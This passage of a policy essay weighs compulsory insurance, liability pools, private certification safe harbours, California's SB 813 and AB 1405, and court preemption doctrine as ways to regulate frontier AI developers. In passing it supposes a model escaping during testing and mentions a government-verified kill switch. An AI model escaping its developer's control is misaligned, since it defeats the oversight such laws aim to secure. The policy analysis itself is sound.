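### Making developers prove they can pay

A licence can also require the developer to prove that it has insurance or other funds to pay for harm. The earlier example shows what this could add. Suppose a mandate requires the $30 million barrier, which reduces the chance of $10 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The developer's engineers know of another precaution, perhaps a change in how they train the model, that would cost $10 million and reduce the chance further, to 0.3%. The regulator can't require this precaution because it doesn't know about it.

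| | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Barrier only | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| Barrier and further precaution | $40 million | $30 million | $70 million |

The further precaution costs $10 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm (0.2% of $10 billion), so society gains $10 million. But a developer that can pay at most $4 billion saves only $8 million, so it declines. If the law made the developer insure against the full $10 billion, and the premium accurately reflected the risk, the precaution would reduce the premium by $20 million and the developer would take it.

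Full insurance would also make the barrier worthwhile, because the barrier would cut the premium by $50 million. The mandate would then be redundant, as in Shavell's model when companies can pay for all the harm they cause and can't avoid being sued. But insurance only corrects for a developer's limited assets. It doesn't help victims prove who harmed them. If the developer escaped liability half the time, the barrier would again save the developer less than it costs, so the mandate would still be needed. The further precaution would save exactly the $10 million it costs.

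### Would anyone sell the insurance?

The example assumes that the insurer knows about the further precaution. If it doesn't, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured developer saves nothing by taking the precaution. Compulsory insurance would then reduce the developer's incentive from $8 million to zero. The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays itself. Here the deductible would have to be $5 billion, more than the developer has, to give the developer a $10 million incentive.

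But the insurer doesn't need perfect knowledge, because the developer will take the precaution if its premium falls by just over $10 million, about half of the true saving. Insurers may also be better than officials at finding such precautions, because their own money is at risk. They can require an inspection before selling a policy, and they can charge more for a doubtful safeguard instead of having to approve or reject it.

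Pricing the risk would be much harder. An insurer would expect such an accident once in 200 policies if the chance were 0.5%, and once in about 333 if it were 0.3%. With only a handful of frontier developers to insure, it could wait a very long time before it could tell from its claims records which rate was right. So it would have to rely on the same safety cases and tests as a licensing authority.

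Insurers also prefer independent risks. A house fire in Ohio doesn't cause one in Texas, but a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Cover of $10 billion for one company would also be enormous compared with worldwide premiums for all cyber insurance, which were only about $15 billion in 2024.

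An insurer that did offer the policy would charge far more than the expected loss. Suppose it had to set aside $2 billion of capital and earn 8% a year on it. That would add $160 million to the yearly premium, on top of $30 million for expected claims. The discount for the further precaution could still be $20 million, so developers would still have an incentive to take it, but the total price might drive smaller developers out of the market.

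In this example, a legislature could require well under the full $10 billion and still achieve much of the same effect. The further precaution pays for itself once the developer is liable for more than $5 billion, and the barrier once it is liable for more than $6 billion. If the accident happened, the victims would still bear the rest of the loss.

Another model is the American Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has combined private insurance for nuclear operators with a limit on their liability. Each operator now buys about $500 million of cover per site. If an accident exceeds that amount, all operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier AI would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But a flat contribution wouldn't reward a developer for its own precautions, and the public would bear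 most of any loss above the limit. Compulsory insurance is therefore worth trying for large accidents that insurers can price at least roughly, but the authority would still need the power to refuse a licence to guard against catastrophe.

### Trading lawsuits for certification

The other combinations add duties. A safe harbour takes one away, by protecting a developer from some lawsuits in return for meeting a standard.

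*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most developed case for combining these approaches. Ball proposes that government license several private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, and it would remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing. Ball also suggests that the protection could be reduced or removed for the largest disasters.

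One of his reasons is that a government agency would struggle to keep up with the technology. He also thinks a single regulator would attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens, and that competing private bodies could try different methods. He compares AI to other general tools, such as the telephone. If someone uses a telephone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the phone company.

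One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Ball replies that government could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. This gives developers a reason to prefer a careful certifier, but officials might hesitate to withdraw a licence if that would suddenly expose half the industry to lawsuits. A more usable penalty would be to make certifiers put up their own money and lose it if they were negligent.

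The telephone comparison is only partly convincing. A phone company can't make fraud much harder without listening to calls, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and some developers do this better than others.

The example of the further precaution shows how a safe harbour can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm. If the precaution prevents customer misuse and the certifier doesn't require it, certification reduces what the developer saves by taking it from $8 million to zero. Ball could reply that private certifiers would know the technology better than officials and would soon discover the precaution. If he is right, the standard would improve quickly enough to replace some of the pressure from lawsuits. If he is wrong, the safe harbour would remove the incentive to take precautions where the standard was weakest.

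A safe harbour also makes more sense in a voluntary scheme than in a licensing law. Ball offers it because developers would otherwise have little reason to join. A licensing authority can already make developers meet its standards, so offering a safe harbour would give up the benefits of liability for little in return. The best argument for an exception, drawn from Kolstad and colleagues' work, is that if fear of lawsuits is making developers too cautious, some protection could correct that.

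### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as a much broader version of this idea. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have protected anyone sued for injury or property damage caused by a certified AI model or application, except for intentional misconduct. That protection would have extended to recklessness and gross negligence, which Ball's proposal excludes.

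The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the software's developer. The analysis warned that certified companies might avoid looking for dangers, because dangers they didn't know about couldn't be used to prove intent. Consumer lawyers added that courts could already take good standards into account without granting immunity. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that independent experts could adapt standards faster than a traditional agency. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that its terms were vague, and TechNet preferred existing standards bodies.

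In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. By July 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption, judging by the list of provisions in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). That version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but legislators removed the commission before passing the bill.

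Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers can pay these auditors, but the payment can't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire one to develop or use AI in California, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

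California's final framework includes no protection from lawsuits. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the meaning is unclear but that a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The provision probably changes little, because American courts generally let juries consider a company's compliance with safety standards anyway. An audit could also hurt a developer if it identified a fault that the developer then ignored, because the victim's lawyers would want to show it to the jury.

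Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take jobs in which a financial interest would be likely to affect their judgement, and they must keep their reports for ten years. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the two laws would add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

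California's licensing is therefore stricter for inspectors than for developers. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to bring forward much of the work to 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including auditors stationed inside frontier AI companies and a "kill switch" that the government would verify. These measures would move the state from voluntary audits towards design mandates with outside inspection.

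### When does federal approval block a claim?

A safe harbour can also arise without anyone calling it one. A 1976 federal law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled in two cases on when this prevents patients from suing under state law.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that had failed. The FDA had let Medtronic sell it because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. That review took about 20 hours on average and didn't establish that the device was safe, so the Court allowed her claims to proceed. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, which took about 1,200 hours on average and fixed the details of the design. The Court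 held that the approval had imposed federal requirements on that device, so a jury couldn't use state law to demand a different design. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

If Congress put the same kind of clause in an AI licensing statute, a detailed review of a model would probably block claims about the features it covered, while a simple filing probably would not. Without such a clause, victims would be in a stronger position to sue. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label, partly because Congress had never enacted a similar clause for drugs.

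A reasonable argument for the result in *Riegel* is that an agency can weigh a device's benefits to all patients against its dangers, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device injured. But an agency can base its approval only on what it knows at the time, and much of that comes from the manufacturer. In the invented example, blocking claims would remove the $8 million incentive to take the precaution that the regulator had missed. It would also remove that incentive for the models that received the closest review, which are likely to be the most dangerous.

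Congress could prevent a licence from displacing state liability law by stating that the licence is only a minimum. If it wanted to give developers more certainty, it could block only claims about a design choice that the licensing authority had specifically examined, and only if the developer had disclosed everything it knew. Congress would have to spell out the disclosure condition, because in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) the Supreme Court barred state claims that a company had deceived the FDA to get a product cleared.

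### The case against combining

Critics can fairly object that developers and the public would pay for two systems. A developer would need lawyers and insurance as well as licence applications and audits, and the government would have to fund both a regulator and the courts. Shavell left these administrative costs out of his model. In the invented example, the barrier produces a net gain of $20 million, so a mandate that cost more than that per developer to write and enforce wouldn't be worth having. Each additional tool should therefore bring benefits greater than its own cost. Regulators can reduce the cost by accepting one audit for several purposes, which SB 813 requires California's agency to do where practicable.

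Duties can also conflict. A licence might forbid a developer to change its model without approval, while the developer could be held liable for not repairing a known danger at once. Makers of generic drugs faced a similar conflict because federal law requires their labels to match those of the original drug. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients therefore couldn't sue them for failing to add stronger warnings. Makers of brand-name drugs, by contrast, can strengthen a warning first and seek the FDA's approval afterwards. An AI licence should include a similar rule for urgent safety repairs. The developer could restrict its model or add a safeguard immediately, and the authority would review the change within days.

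A harder problem is that combining these tools can blur responsibility. If a licensed, audited and insured model causes a disaster, the developer can cite the regulator's approval, and the regulator can cite the auditor's report. People may also take less care if they assume that someone else is checking, as the FAA and Boeing arguably did with the 737 MAX. The best remedy is to keep the developer fully liable to victims, whoever approved the model. The developer could then try to recover some of the money from a careless auditor. This would settle who pays but wouldn't guarantee that anyone checked properly, so the law also needs to assign a specific body to examine each part of the safety case.

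Even without a formal safe harbour, a jury may infer from a government licence that the developer was careful. The economic models suggest that if officials deliberately set the standard below the ideal level of care, meeting it doesn't show that a developer did enough, but failing to meet it is strong evidence that the developer did too little. Courts should therefore give a breach much more weight than compliance. Judges could explain this to juries, and a statute could require them to.

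The last objection is that risk-based rules are enough on their own. They are cheaper than licensing and easier to update, and they don't require officials to understand every model. Developers have also found some serious dangers themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos's hacking abilities. This objection is right for most AI systems, and a tiered law would leave those systems under risk-based rules.

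It is much weaker for models that could do more damage than their developers could pay for. The developer in the example could honestly assess its risks, calculate that the barrier would cost it $30 million and save it $20 million, and write down its reasons for not installing it. It might have followed its own safety plan, and the public would still be $20 million worse off. Some developers accept that risk-based rules aren't enough for these models. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for rules that would keep a model off the market if it failed to meet high safety standards.
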